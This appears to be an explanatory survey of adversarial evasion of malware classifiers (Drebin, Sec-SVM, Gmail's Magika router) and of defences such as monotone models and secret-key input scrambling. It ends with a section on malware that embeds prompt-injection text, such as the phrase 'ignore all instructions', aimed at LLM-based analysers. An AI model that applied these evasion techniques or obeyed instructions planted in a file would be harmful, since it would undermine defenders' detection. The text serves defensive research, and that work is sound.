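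The altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. Some of the other 11% may also have worked, because natural variation between runs can look like damage. Tarallo's researchers were the only ones in this section who measured an attack's success rate on Windows malware and also checked systematically whether the altered programs still did the same things.

### Scores that added content can't lower

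Most of these attacks only add to the malware, so they can be resisted by a monotone detector, one whose malicious score never falls when a feature increases. The PDF detector that Chen and colleagues tested is an example. If the score is a weighted sum, no feature may have a negative weight.

Suppose a detector adds 3 points if a program deletes backups, subtracts 4 if it has a valid signature from a trusted company, and uses a threshold of 2. Ransomware that deletes backups scores 3, but only −1 if its author obtains a signature by fraud. A monotone detector gives no credit for the signature, so the ransomware still scores 3. However, a genuine backup tool that deletes old copies also scores 3, which causes a false alarm.

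Microsoft began using monotone models in its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It reported in 2019 that they detected less malware overall than ordinary models but caught some that harmless-looking features would otherwise have disguised. Defender therefore runs both kinds and combines their results. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that no other model blocked. Microsoft also said this design was key to preventing attacks like the one with the game's text. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applied the same idea to programs as they run. In principle, the idea should also help against Tarallo, which can only add calls, provided that adding calls can't lower the detector's feature values.

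That condition matters for static detectors too. If a certain byte makes up 20% of a file, doubling the file's size with other bytes lowers its share to 10%. A detector that uses such percentages can therefore lose evidence even if it has no negative weights. Gimenez and colleagues define a robust detector as one for which

$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau$$

for every program $P'$ that the attacker can make from $P$. Here $\phi$ turns a program into features, $f$ is the score, and $\tau$ is the threshold. They prove that this holds if the attacker's changes can never lower a feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. Unlike randomised smoothing, the guarantee has no limit on the size of the change, so it still holds if someone adds many megabytes.

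To meet the first condition, they picked 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions. The table compares these with EMBER. The accuracy measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the share of the 200 malicious files that none of the eight attacks could disguise.

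| Detector | Features | AUC | Files that stayed detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |

Only the monotone detector in the last row has a guarantee, and it is much less accurate. It ranked a harmless file above a malicious one in 23.8% of pairs, compared with 7.7% for ordinary trees using the same 40 features. Choosing better features gave nearly the same protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but without a proof. The guarantee fails if the attacker can lower the value of one of the 40 features, for example by rewriting the source code to use fewer imports.

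Gimenez and colleagues show that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one with suitably processed features, so better features could in theory remove much of the loss in accuracy. Their system, ERDALT, is designed to learn that processing from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one function with an equivalent one, the first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT searches for weighted combinations of features, like this sum, that known attacks can't lower, and passes them to a monotone network.

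With EMBER features and 1,033 adversarial examples to learn from, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96% of the files. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of change it has learned. Adversarial training resisted the attacks about as well and was more accurate, with an AUC of up to 97.6%. Removing every feature that the example attacks could lower let ordinary boosted trees resist all the attacks, with an AUC of 93.8%, though an attacker with a new kind of change might still get through.

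## Android malware that must keep working after it is changed

Many of the attacks on Windows detectors changed only lists of features, or produced files that the researchers didn't report running. Researchers have examined more closely whether altered Android apps still work, mostly in attacks on a detector called Drebin. Their results depend heavily on how carefully they checked this.

### How Drebin scores an app

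Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed Drebin to run on the phone. A phone has too little computing power to monitor every app as it runs, so Drebin uses static detection, which examines an app without running it. Drebin reads the app's compiled code and its manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app requests, the hardware it needs, and its components, such as screens and background services. The code shows which sensitive system functions the app can call and which network addresses it includes.

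Each feature is 1 if the app contains a particular item and 0 if it doesn't. Drebin adds up the weights of the items it finds and flags the app if the total is 0 or more. In the original test, on 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones, it detected 94% of the malware with a false positive rate of about 1% (Security Affairs, *DREBIN Android app detects 94 percent of mobile malware*).

Suppose a malicious app has the first three features in this invented example, and the constant in the weighted sum is −1.0.

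| Feature | Weight | In the malicious app? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | 1.5 | Yes |
| A certain web address | 0.9 | Yes |
| A call that reads the phone's identity number | 0.8 | Yes |
| A certain settings screen | −1.4 | No |
| A certain music service | −0.9 | No |
| A certain hardware requirement | −0.3 | No |

The app scores 2.2, so Drebin flags it. The attacker can't remove the text-message permission if the malware makes money by sending texts. But adding the settings screen and the music service would lower the score to −0.1, and the app would pass. An attacker who knows the weights therefore changes features in order of weight, starting with the largest.

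### Spreading the weights

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tried to make this attack harder by limiting the size of every weight, which forces their version of Drebin, called Sec-SVM, to spread its evidence over many features. If no weight is larger than 0.5, an attacker needs at least five changes to get an app that scores 2.2 past the detector, since four can lower the score by at most 2.0.

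The attack was simulated on feature lists, with detection thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. Changing two features lowered ordinary Drebin's detection rate to 60%, but the attacker had to change 15 to do the same to Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM detected only slightly less unaltered malware than Drebin did.

This protection is limited because, after enough changes, the malware's feature lists looked almost the same as those of harmless apps, and no learning method can separate identical lists. Demontis and colleagues argued that an attacker would struggle to make so many changes to a real app without breaking it. They didn't build any of the altered apps, so their experiment couldn't test this.

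### From a feature list back to an app

Drebin can turn any app into a feature list, but no general method turns a feature list back into an app. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem. Many different apps can produce the same list, some lists match no working app, and a list doesn't specify the code an app would need. Someone attacking an image classifier hardly faces this problem, because changing a pixel value directly produces a new image.

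In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out four constraints that an attack on real objects has to specify, and designed an attack on Drebin meant to satisfy all four.

| Constraint | What it means | How their attack tried to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes the attacker can make | It only adds code, taken from harmless apps |
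| Preserved behaviour | What the altered object must still do | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it | Nearly all the added code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Simple cleaning must not undo the change | Analysis tools can't easily tell that the added code never runs |

Real code rarely adds just one feature. A settings screen may call system functions and refer to other parts of the app it came from, and each of these can be a feature too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra ones side-effect features. If $z$ is the original app, $T(z)$ the altered one and $\phi$ the step that extracts features, then

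$$\phi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $x$ is the original feature list, $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ is the side effects.

In the invented example, suppose the code for the settings screen also adds a feature with a weight of 0.6, and the code for the music service adds one with a weight of 1.1. The screen then lowers the score by only 0.8, and the music service raises it by 0.2. The attacker expected a score of −0.1, but the app scores 1.6, so Drebin still flags it.

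### Transplanting code from harmless apps

The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues accounts for side effects by collecting pieces of code in advance. For each of the 500 features that Drebin treats as the strongest signs of harmlessness, it searches for harmless apps with that feature and copies the relevant code and the code it depends on. It puts each piece into a nearly empty test app to see which features come with it, and discards pieces that would raise the score overall. For each malicious app, it then picks the pieces that lower the score most until the predicted total is low enough, and inserts them all at once.

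The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, and they altered only malware that the detector had caught. Ordinary Drebin caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps. On these apps, at least, the hardened detector, Sec-SVM, caught far fewer even before any attack, at 4,108.

Every altered app evaded its detector, including Sec-SVM, not counting apps for which the code-insertion tool reported an error. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000. Evading Sec-SVM required more feature changes than evading ordinary Drebin, but the finished apps were similar in size and complexity. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features "overestimates" how robust Sec-SVM is.

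The altered apps were checked by installing and starting them on a simulated phone. This can catch an app that crashes immediately, but it can't show that the malware still does its damage.

### Did the altered apps still work?

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, tested much more thoroughly whether altered apps still worked. They ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, using the same method to operate both. An altered app passed if it didn't crash, the added code didn't run, and it made all the security-related system calls recorded from the original.

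The transplantation attack's published code built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, because the tool that inserted code couldn't handle the condition meant to stop the inserted code from running. Scano and colleagues repaired this, and all 100 apps then installed, but none of the 50 they tested ran, because Android rejected faulty code that the tool had added along with the transplanted pieces. The apps ran after a second repair.

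The table also includes DroidBreaker, the researchers' own attack, and ADE, a 2020 attack that makes smaller edits. ADE couldn't build any apps from the researchers' collection, so the researchers tested apps that ADE's designers had published.

| Attack | Ran without crashing | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, as published | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, first repair | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
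| Transplantation, both repairs | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the fully repaired attack. The published code was sensitive to the versions of the tools it used, so some of the failures may not have occurred in the original experiment. Malware can also behave differently from one run to the next, as the Tarallo experiments on Windows showed, which could explain some of the mismatches. But this variation can't easily explain why DroidBreaker did so much better in the same test.

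Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that broke when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them, even with no other changes. In the other two, the monitoring software couldn't record all the calls. The researchers don't count any of the four against the attack, but an attacker who had to rebuild the first two apps would still have broken malware.

### Smaller edits

DroidBreaker avoids most side effects by adding or hiding individual items, such as a permission, a system call or a web address, instead of transplanting whole pieces of an app. It first tests which edits let the app be rebuilt. For a white-box attack, it then records how each edit affects each feature. If $E_{ij}$ is 1 when edit $j$ adds feature $i$, −1 when it removes it and 0 otherwise, the edit changes a linear detector's score by

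$$\sum_i w_i E_{ij}$$

as long as it adds only features that the app lacks. For the settings screen, the sum is −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8, so the attacker plans with the real effect. Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that attackers generally can't calculate side effects exactly in advance. Scano and colleagues found that, for Drebin, they could do it by matching the names of the edited items to the names of the features.

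They also tested a black-box version that uses only the detector's score and may submit up to 40 variants of each app. They compared it with an earlier query attack, AdvDroidZero, on apps from 2020 to 2022. APIGraph is a detector that groups system functions with similar purposes. The figures in brackets are estimates of how many apps evaded the detector and still worked.

| Detector | DroidBreaker | AdvDroidZero |
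|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 96% (88%) | 31% (18%) |
| Sec-SVM | 95% (87%) | 33% (19%) |
| APIGraph | 85% (78%) | 30% (17%) |

Each estimate is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of apps that kept their behaviour in a separate sample, which was 92% for DroidBreaker and 56% for AdvDroidZero. This assumes that apps that evade the detector are as likely to work as those that don't.

DroidBreaker also reduced detection by commercial products. On average, 27% of the engines on VirusTotal flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Re-signing the original apps with a new certificate, which changes the file's fingerprint but not the code, lowered the rate only to 22%, so most of the drop came from DroidBreaker's edits.

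Scano and colleagues don't require their apps to meet the last two of the four constraints. They argue that an attacker who only has to fool a detector doesn't need to fool a human analyst, and that nobody had asked analysts whether transplanted code looked genuine. They also say that no learned malware detector yet removes unused code, partly because such code is hard to identify reliably. This is a fair description of current detectors, but defenders could start removing unused code in response. The researchers believe they could harden DroidBreaker against that but didn't test it.

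### Learning a strategy from verdicts alone

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) objected in *REPLICANT* that most earlier attacks needed the detector's scores, which a real attacker may not see, and started from scratch with every app. They also objected that papers tended to introduce a new set of possible changes together with a new way of choosing among them, so readers couldn't tell which of the two had made the attack stronger.

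REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It first trains against a substitute detector. At each step, it either adds a piece of code from a harmless app to the malware or submits the current version to the detector. It loses one point for each addition and each failed submission, and gains 100 for evading the detector. It then uses the learned strategy on the real detector, which returns only "harmless" or "malicious".

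The researchers tested seven types of detector with three sets of features, on apps from 2021 to 2024. All the attacks were limited to 20 submissions per app, and nearly all chose from the same pieces of code. When the substitute had the same design and features as the real detector, REPLICANT evaded it with 96.6% of the malware. Averaged over all 1,764 pairs of substitute and real detectors, many poorly matched, REPLICANT succeeded with 78.8%, the selection method of Pierazzi and colleagues with 65.2%, and random selection with 59.4%. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from having suitable code to add, and a smaller share comes from the learned strategy.

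These rates cover only malware that every detector in the comparison had caught. Detectors trained on 2021 apps missed an average of 63.8% of malware from 2022 even without any attack, so an author of new malware might get past them without REPLICANT.

### Training against REPLICANT

McFadden and colleagues also used REPLICANT for adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new white-box attacker against the detector, collected every successful disguise it found during training, and retrained the detector on them. For comparison, they did the same with Pierazzi and colleagues' selection method. The table shows how often white-box attacks succeeded afterwards, averaged over the seven detectors.

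| Detector trained against | REPLICANT attack | Pierazzi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method | 62.4% | 35.6% |

REPLICANT tries many routes while it learns, so the detector trains on a wider range of disguises. The other method always takes the most helpful piece next and keeps producing similar disguises. Training against REPLICANT lowered the average F1 score on unaltered apps from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100 in the first month of testing. Some detectors lost much more, such as Sec-SVM, which fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

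The protection depended heavily on the attacker having no new code to add. In another experiment, the researchers trained detectors against REPLICANT with only half of the code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an attacker with all the pieces. Real attackers can collect code from any harmless app, so a defender would have to keep updating the training examples.

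Ordinary retraining can also weaken the protection from adversarial training. Each month, the researchers labelled 400 new apps that the detector was unsure about and added them to its training data. Over three years, the average success rate of a white-box attack was 0.1% against adversarially trained detectors left unchanged and 19.4% against those updated this way. When every update also included new adversarial examples, the rate was 0.6%, and accuracy on unaltered apps was almost the same as with ordinary updates. However, the attacker used the same strategy throughout and never learned from the updated detectors.

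### Does robustness on feature lists carry over to apps?

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real apps can succeed only if some permitted change to the feature list would also succeed. So if a defender can prove that no permitted change gets a malicious app's feature list past the detector, no altered version of the app will get past it either. This holds only if the permitted changes include every side effect that real code can have. The guarantees for monotone detectors use the same reasoning.

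Sec-SVM offers no such proof, only evidence that an attacker has to change more features. How many more depends on the attack. In a white-box test, DroidBreaker evaded both detectors every time, changing an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. An attack that edits only the feature list needed the same number of changes. The repaired transplantation attack also still worked against Sec-SVM, changing 26.6 features compared with 20.7 for Drebin. This increase was less than a third because transplanting whole pieces of code adds many features anyway. Editing only the feature list therefore gave a good estimate of the number of changes for small edits but a poor one for transplanted code.

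The transplantation attack also changed more features than planned, because the insertion tool later added supporting code. The planned changes averaged only 5.0 features for Drebin and 13.3 for Sec-SVM.

This matters for REPLICANT because McFadden and colleagues calculated its results from the known effects of transplanted pieces and didn't report building or running the altered apps. Extra features could raise or lower a real app's score, so the true success rates could be higher or lower than reported. Some of the apps might also stop working. The low success rates after adversarial training are also uncertain, because the extra features could take a real app outside the range of examples the detector trained on.

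## How Gmail's file-type model misrouted malware

Gmail checks an attachment with a scanner designed for that type of file, so an attacker who disguises the file type may not have to fool the scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* on Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify file types. They changed a few bytes to make Magika mistake one file type for another, and got a malicious PDF through Gmail. All ten researchers were at Google or Google DeepMind, and seven had also worked on Magika.

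### Why Gmail needs a router

Gmail looks for malware in three stages. A fast check first compares the attachment with signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, a router identifies the file type. A scanner specialised for that type, such as PDF or Windows program, then examines the file more thoroughly. These scanners use too much computing power to run on every attachment. According to Google's *Magika* (2024), the post announcing the model's release, Google's services handle hundreds of billions of files a week.

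A sender can give a file any name, so Magika identifies its type from the contents alone. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (*Magika*, 2024) trained the model on 24 million files of 113 types, and its average F1 score on test files was 99%. Google reported that the improvement over its handwritten rules let its specialised document scanners check 11% more files. Magika therefore helped catch ordinary malware, but it also gave attackers a new component to target.

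The version that Nasr and colleagues attacked read only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Fratantonio and colleagues wanted an answer in under 10 milliseconds on a single processor, including the time to read the file. With a fixed amount of input, the network takes the same time on a small text file as on a huge video. They considered reading more but found that this used more resources and slowed the model down, partly because it had to jump between positions in large files.

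A fast model can read more than 1,536 bytes, however. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026) describes a model from the security company CrowdStrike that reads up to 8 kilobytes and is almost four times as fast as Magika. It handles only text formats such as source code and ignores the middle of a long file, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers.

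### Why attackers could download Gmail's model

Google published Magika's code and parameters in February 2024 so that other developers could identify files more accurately. Fratantonio and colleagues never presented the model as robust, and they warned that attackers could use the open version to find small changes to a file that would mislead it.

Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the published version. They sent several files through Gmail and found that it behaved like the public model. At that time, the two had exactly the same parameters, so an attacker could prepare a white-box attack without stealing anything or sending Gmail any test files.

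### How the gradient narrows the search

Thirteen bytes have $256^{13}$, or about $2\times10^{31}$, possible values, and the attacker also has to choose where to put them. Nasr and colleagues made the search manageable by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models by adding text to a prompt.

The gradient shows which of the editable bytes most affect the model's answer, and whether raising or lowering each one would help the attack. Because bytes change only in whole steps, the gradient is a rough guide. The attack therefore uses it to shortlist single-byte changes, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that misleads the model most. It then recalculates the gradient and repeats the process. Testing more candidates per round helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 8,000.

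The researchers tested this on 1,130 files, ten of each type. At first they ignored whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files.

This measures how easily Magika confuses file types, not how much malware gets past Gmail. The files came from Magika's own test set, and its designers had left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged. The attack also counted as successful whenever Magika gave a wrong type, even if the mistake might not matter. For example, an Excel file labeled as a Word document may still go to a scanner for Office files.

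### Bytes that a file can spare

An altered file helps an attacker only if it still opens and does its damage. Android malware is subject to the same problem-space constraint. The operating system must recognise the altered file, often from a few fixed bytes at the start, and the program that opens it must find everything it needs.

Most formats still leave attackers plenty of room to add bytes. They allow comments, titles and other descriptive data, or keep old fields that current software ignores. Some archive formats don't have to start at the first byte of the file. Programs skip this material, but Magika reads it if it falls within the 1,536 bytes. Nasr and colleagues estimate that an attacker can control more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes in most common binary formats.

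Albertini (2024) compared several tools in *LibMagic, Yara, TrID, Magika… An overview of file type identifiers* and concluded that people can fool all of them to some extent. Albertini, who also worked on both Google studies, notes that Magika was trained only on standard files. Its training data therefore included few of the unusual but valid files that an attacker can make.

Nasr and colleagues repeated their attack on seven formats (PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and Linux programs) while changing only spare bytes. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in every format. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, it always succeeded. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

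Thirteen bytes are about 0.0003% of a five-megabyte file but 0.8% of what Magika reads. The change looks so small mainly because Magika reads almost none of a large file.

The researchers designed these edits to keep malware working, but checked malicious behaviour only for the files in their Gmail demonstration. In the Android tests by Scano and colleagues, supposedly harmless additions often broke apps. But editing a comment is much less likely to break a file than inserting code, so the rate for working malware in these formats is probably close to 90%.

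### One PDF through Gmail

For the full test, Nasr and colleagues got permission from the Gmail team and chose one malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so signature checks were unlikely to stop it.

The researchers also had to remove the ".pdf" extension from the PDF's name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. Gmail blocked files ending in ".exe" as soon as someone tried to attach them. It also used older file-type tools alongside Magika, so the researchers altered the PDF to mislead those too. Gmail then delivered the PDF to a second account they controlled.

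The missing extension could make the attack less effective, because many computers use the extension to choose which program opens a file. The altered PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can also recognise a file from its contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

This shows that the attack could work against the complete system, but a single file can't give a success rate. Nasr and colleagues state in their overview that, without the changes, the correct scanner would catch the malware. However, they don't report a control test in which they sent the same PDF with its extension removed but without changing the bytes to mislead Magika. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the whole attack worked than of how much Magika's mistake contributed.

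Attackers had already found other ways to exploit routing. Koch, Dixon and colleagues studied polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats, in *Where the Polyglots Are* (2024). A polyglot might open as a picture in one program and run as malware in another. Their survey of security reports found 15 attacks that used polyglots, and they collected 30 of the files. They also cite a test in which four commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. They think the products probably treated the files as images and never analysed the Java part, but they couldn't prove it. They recommend blocking polyglots or sending them to a scanner for each format.

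### Keeping the production model private

The simplest defence against the white-box attack is for Gmail to run a private model that differs from the public one, which forces the attacker to rely on transfer or query attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make the two models different, using the same 1,130 files.

They first retrained Magika with different random starting values. Changes made against one substitute now succeeded 35% of the time with 10 bytes, compared with at least 90% in the white-box attack. But an attacker can train many substitutes and look for changes that raise their average loss:

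$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta_i, x, y)$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters of substitute $i$, $x$ is the altered file and $y$ is its true type. A change that fools many models probably exploits something they all learned rather than an accident of one model's training. With more substitutes, the attack became almost as effective as one built against the private model.

Next, they gave the private model a different arrangement of layers. Attacks built on a single substitute then transferred even less often, but training substitutes with varied designs restored some of the lost success.

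They then changed which 1,536 bytes the private model read, shifting each segment by up to a few hundred bytes. An attacker who didn't know the exact positions might change bytes the model never read. But the number of plausible positions was limited, and an attacker could raise the success rate above 90% by training up to 4,096 substitutes with different positions. An attacker could also submit test files and use the system's classifications to work out the likely positions, which reduced the number of substitutes needed.

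### Adversarial training and mismatched gradients

The fourth defence, adversarial training, made the private model more resistant to changes no larger than those used in training, but larger changes succeeded almost every time. The table shows the model's accuracy on unaltered files.

| Bytes changed in training | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 15 | Below 90% |

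If the test files were representative, a drop in accuracy from 99% to 97% would mean two billion more misidentified files for every 100 billion that Google processes. That could send more ordinary malware to the wrong scanner, even without gradient-based attacks.

The comparison may be unfair to adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues searched for the worst changes against the fixed public model, whereas Mądry and colleagues searched against the model being trained. The first approach is a reasonable way to prepare for transfer attacks, but it doesn't show how well the second, stronger form of training would have worked.

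Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) proposed the fifth defence, similarity unpairing, in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They studied the case where a company runs a large image classifier on its servers and puts a smaller version on customers' phones. An attacker who extracted the phone model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the server's classifier.

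Transfer attacks work best when the two models' gradients point in similar directions, because the same change then misleads both. Similarity unpairing trains the public model to stay accurate while making its gradient differ from the private model's. It minimises

$$L + \lambda\,\frac{g_{\text{public}}\cdot g_{\text{private}}}{\|g_{\text{public}}\|\,\|g_{\text{private}}\|}$$

The first term, $L$, is the public model's ordinary loss. The fraction is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. $\lambda$ sets the fraction's weight.

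This hardly affected the public model's accuracy, and it reduced transfer when the attacker had only that model. But an attacker who knew about the defence could use the same method to train more models from the public one, and attacks built against the whole group transferred much better.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

All these defences failed at least partly because attackers could train substitutes similar enough to the private model. Nasr and colleagues therefore wanted a much larger set of possible models, so that an attacker would be unlikely to train a close match.

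They used part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used method of encrypting data. Gmail's model still takes 1,536 bytes, but a program first divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key. The network learns from the scrambled blocks and calculates

$$f_\theta\big(A_K(x_1),\,A_K(x_2),\,\dots,\,A_K(x_{96})\big)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_{96}$ are the original blocks, $K$ is the key and $A_K$ is the scrambling step.

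The network can still learn because the same block always produces the same scrambled block. If many PDFs start with the same 16 bytes, their scrambled versions also share their first 16 bytes. An attacker can train a substitute with another key, but the same edit produces different scrambled bytes in the two models. A change that makes the substitute classify a PDF as a certificate may have no effect on the real model's classification.

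Full AES repeats its scrambling for at least ten rounds, but Gmail's model uses only one. In a standard round, changing one byte of a block changes four bytes of the output. After two rounds, it changes all 16, so nearly identical blocks end up with no obvious similarity. Encryption needs this, but it makes learning much harder, and the model's accuracy fell sharply as the researchers added rounds. Accuracy also fell when they used a version of AES that makes each scrambled block depend on the ones before it.

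Researchers had already tried secret keys on image classifiers. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a method that scrambles small blocks of each picture before the picture enters the network. The method also relies on the key staying secret.

To test the new defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitutes with different keys on similar data and looked for changes that fooled them all. The table compares the results with those of the earlier attacks.

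| Model in production | What the attacker used | Bytes changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public one | Its parameters | 5 | 90% |
| Retrained with other random values | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Retrained on scrambled input | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

Even some of the remaining 20% may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random could also mislead the model. One round of scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, while Magika takes several milliseconds. Google added the defence to Gmail before the study came out, and the researchers report that their original attacks no longer work there.

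### What the key doesn't protect

An attacker who obtains the key and the private model's parameters can still carry out a white-box attack. Replacing a stolen key requires retraining the model, because a network trained with one key can't correctly classify input scrambled with another. The original Magika took almost seven days to train on a computer with one graphics card, so Google could replace the model fairly quickly.

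Query attacks also remain possible. Nasr and colleagues found that attacking the private model directly worked better than transferring changes from substitutes. An attacker can test files by sending them to their own Gmail account, but they would see only whether Gmail delivered the message, not what type Magika chose. They would probably need many more tests than someone who can see the model's output. The researchers tried substitutes with other keys but don't report trying to recover the real key from the system's behaviour, an adaptive attack that would be a harder test of the defence.

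The 50-byte limit is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. A malicious file doesn't have to look convincing to a person, so changing 1,000 bytes may take hardly more effort than changing ten. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare defences. They estimate that most common binary formats have far more than 50 spare bytes, and they found that the defence can fail when someone changes many bytes, even at random. The 20% rate is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

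### No longer the weakest link

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make attacks on Magika difficult enough that the router would no longer be "the weakest link". They didn't try to make the model impossible to fool, because researchers had failed to solve that problem for more than a decade and Gmail needed protection sooner.

A complete solution may be impossible for any model that reads so little of a file. Some formats let the attacker choose most of the bytes the model reads, so malware could give it nearly the same input as a harmless file of another type. A more reliable router would have to examine the file's structure in more depth, which takes time. Albertini describes this as a choice between fast and in-depth scanning.

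A perfect router also wouldn't stop an attacker from fooling the scanner that receives the file. EvadeML disguised all 500 of its malicious PDFs from two research detectors without having to fool a router. Once misrouting a file is harder than evading the correct scanner, further improvements to the router do little to protect users. A partial defence is therefore sensible, especially one that adds less than a microsecond per file.

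But the argument depends on how strong the other components are, and Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how hard it is to evade Gmail's specialised scanners. Nor did they rule out simpler attacks on the router. In a talk the same month, *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, Lagadec (2025) described making the public version of Magika label more than 1,000 malicious scripts as plain text. This took no gradients, only the knowledge that Magika doesn't read most of a file. Lagadec didn't test Gmail, which has other checks. But scrambling the bytes that a model reads doesn't let it read the rest of the file, so the secret key alone wouldn't solve this problem.

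Lagadec recommends checking a file's extension and contents together, because the extension usually determines which program opens the file. Gmail's rule for PDFs already did something similar, which forced Nasr and colleagues to send a file that some recipients would have trouble opening. That restriction hinders the attacker whether or not any model is robust.

### Should Google have published the model?

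Publishing Magika made the attack on Gmail much easier. If it had stayed private, attackers would have had to train substitute models or send test files to Gmail, although the network would have been no more robust.

Openness also helped people find mistakes. In July 2024, more than a year before the study, *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples* (lebr0nli, 2024) reported a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with complete confidence. A maintainer replied that a newer version identified the file correctly, but that making Magika completely resistant to such attacks was "likely an impossible task". The public model is also widely used, with more than one million downloads a month according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025).

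The secret key lets Google keep publishing Magika while using a different model in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an attacker then gains "no advantage" from the public version. Their experiment supports this for attackers who train substitutes with other keys, but it can't rule out every other use of the public code and parameters. Hong and colleagues set a similar goal for models that run on phones, which is that publishing one shouldn't make the server easier to attack.

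Other Magika users, including VirusTotal and people who build their own malware analysis systems, benefit less from the defence. Nasr and colleagues released its code but not the training data, which is proprietary. Anyone who wants a private version needs their own key, a large collection of labelled files and the computing power to train on them. Google says its training set for version 1.0 grew to more than three terabytes. Organisations that can't train their own version and rely on the public model are still using parameters that any attacker can download.

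## Malware that addresses the language model analysing it

Security teams increasingly use large language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors now put text in their files for those models to read. Some of this text states that the file is harmless, and some seems designed to stop the analysis. The text is ordinary language, unlike the altered bytes that misled Gmail's file-type model, and an attacker can write it without access to the language model.

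### How a file's text reaches the model

A compiled program is mostly machine code, but it usually also contains readable text such as error messages and web addresses. A script is readable throughout, including its comments, which are written for people and ignored by the computer. An analysis system extracts this text and gives it to a language model with a question, such as whether the file is malicious or what a function does. The answer may go to a human analyst or feed into an automatic verdict. According to Fetterman's 2026 Cisco Talos report, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, commercial and open-source tools increasingly work this way.

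Analysts can also connect a language model to a disassembler or decompiler, tools that translate machine code into more readable code. Cisco Talos recommends this to understand unknown files faster, but notes that it can raise costs and that models running on an analyst's own computer can process only a limited amount of text.

The model receives its operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the file's text as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to follow the operator and not the file. But the model learns this distinction only from examples, and nothing in its design enforces it. If the file contains a sentence that resembles an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 report from the Slovak security company ESET, attributes the problem to the lack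 of dependable boundaries between trusted instructions and untrusted content in today's language models.

If a suspicious file contains a request not to analyse it, a language model should examine the file more carefully, because an attacker may have written the request. A customs officer would respond the same way to a note in a crate asking inspectors not to search it. But the model first has to recognise that the request came from the file and not from the analyst.

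### Meaning instead of small numerical changes

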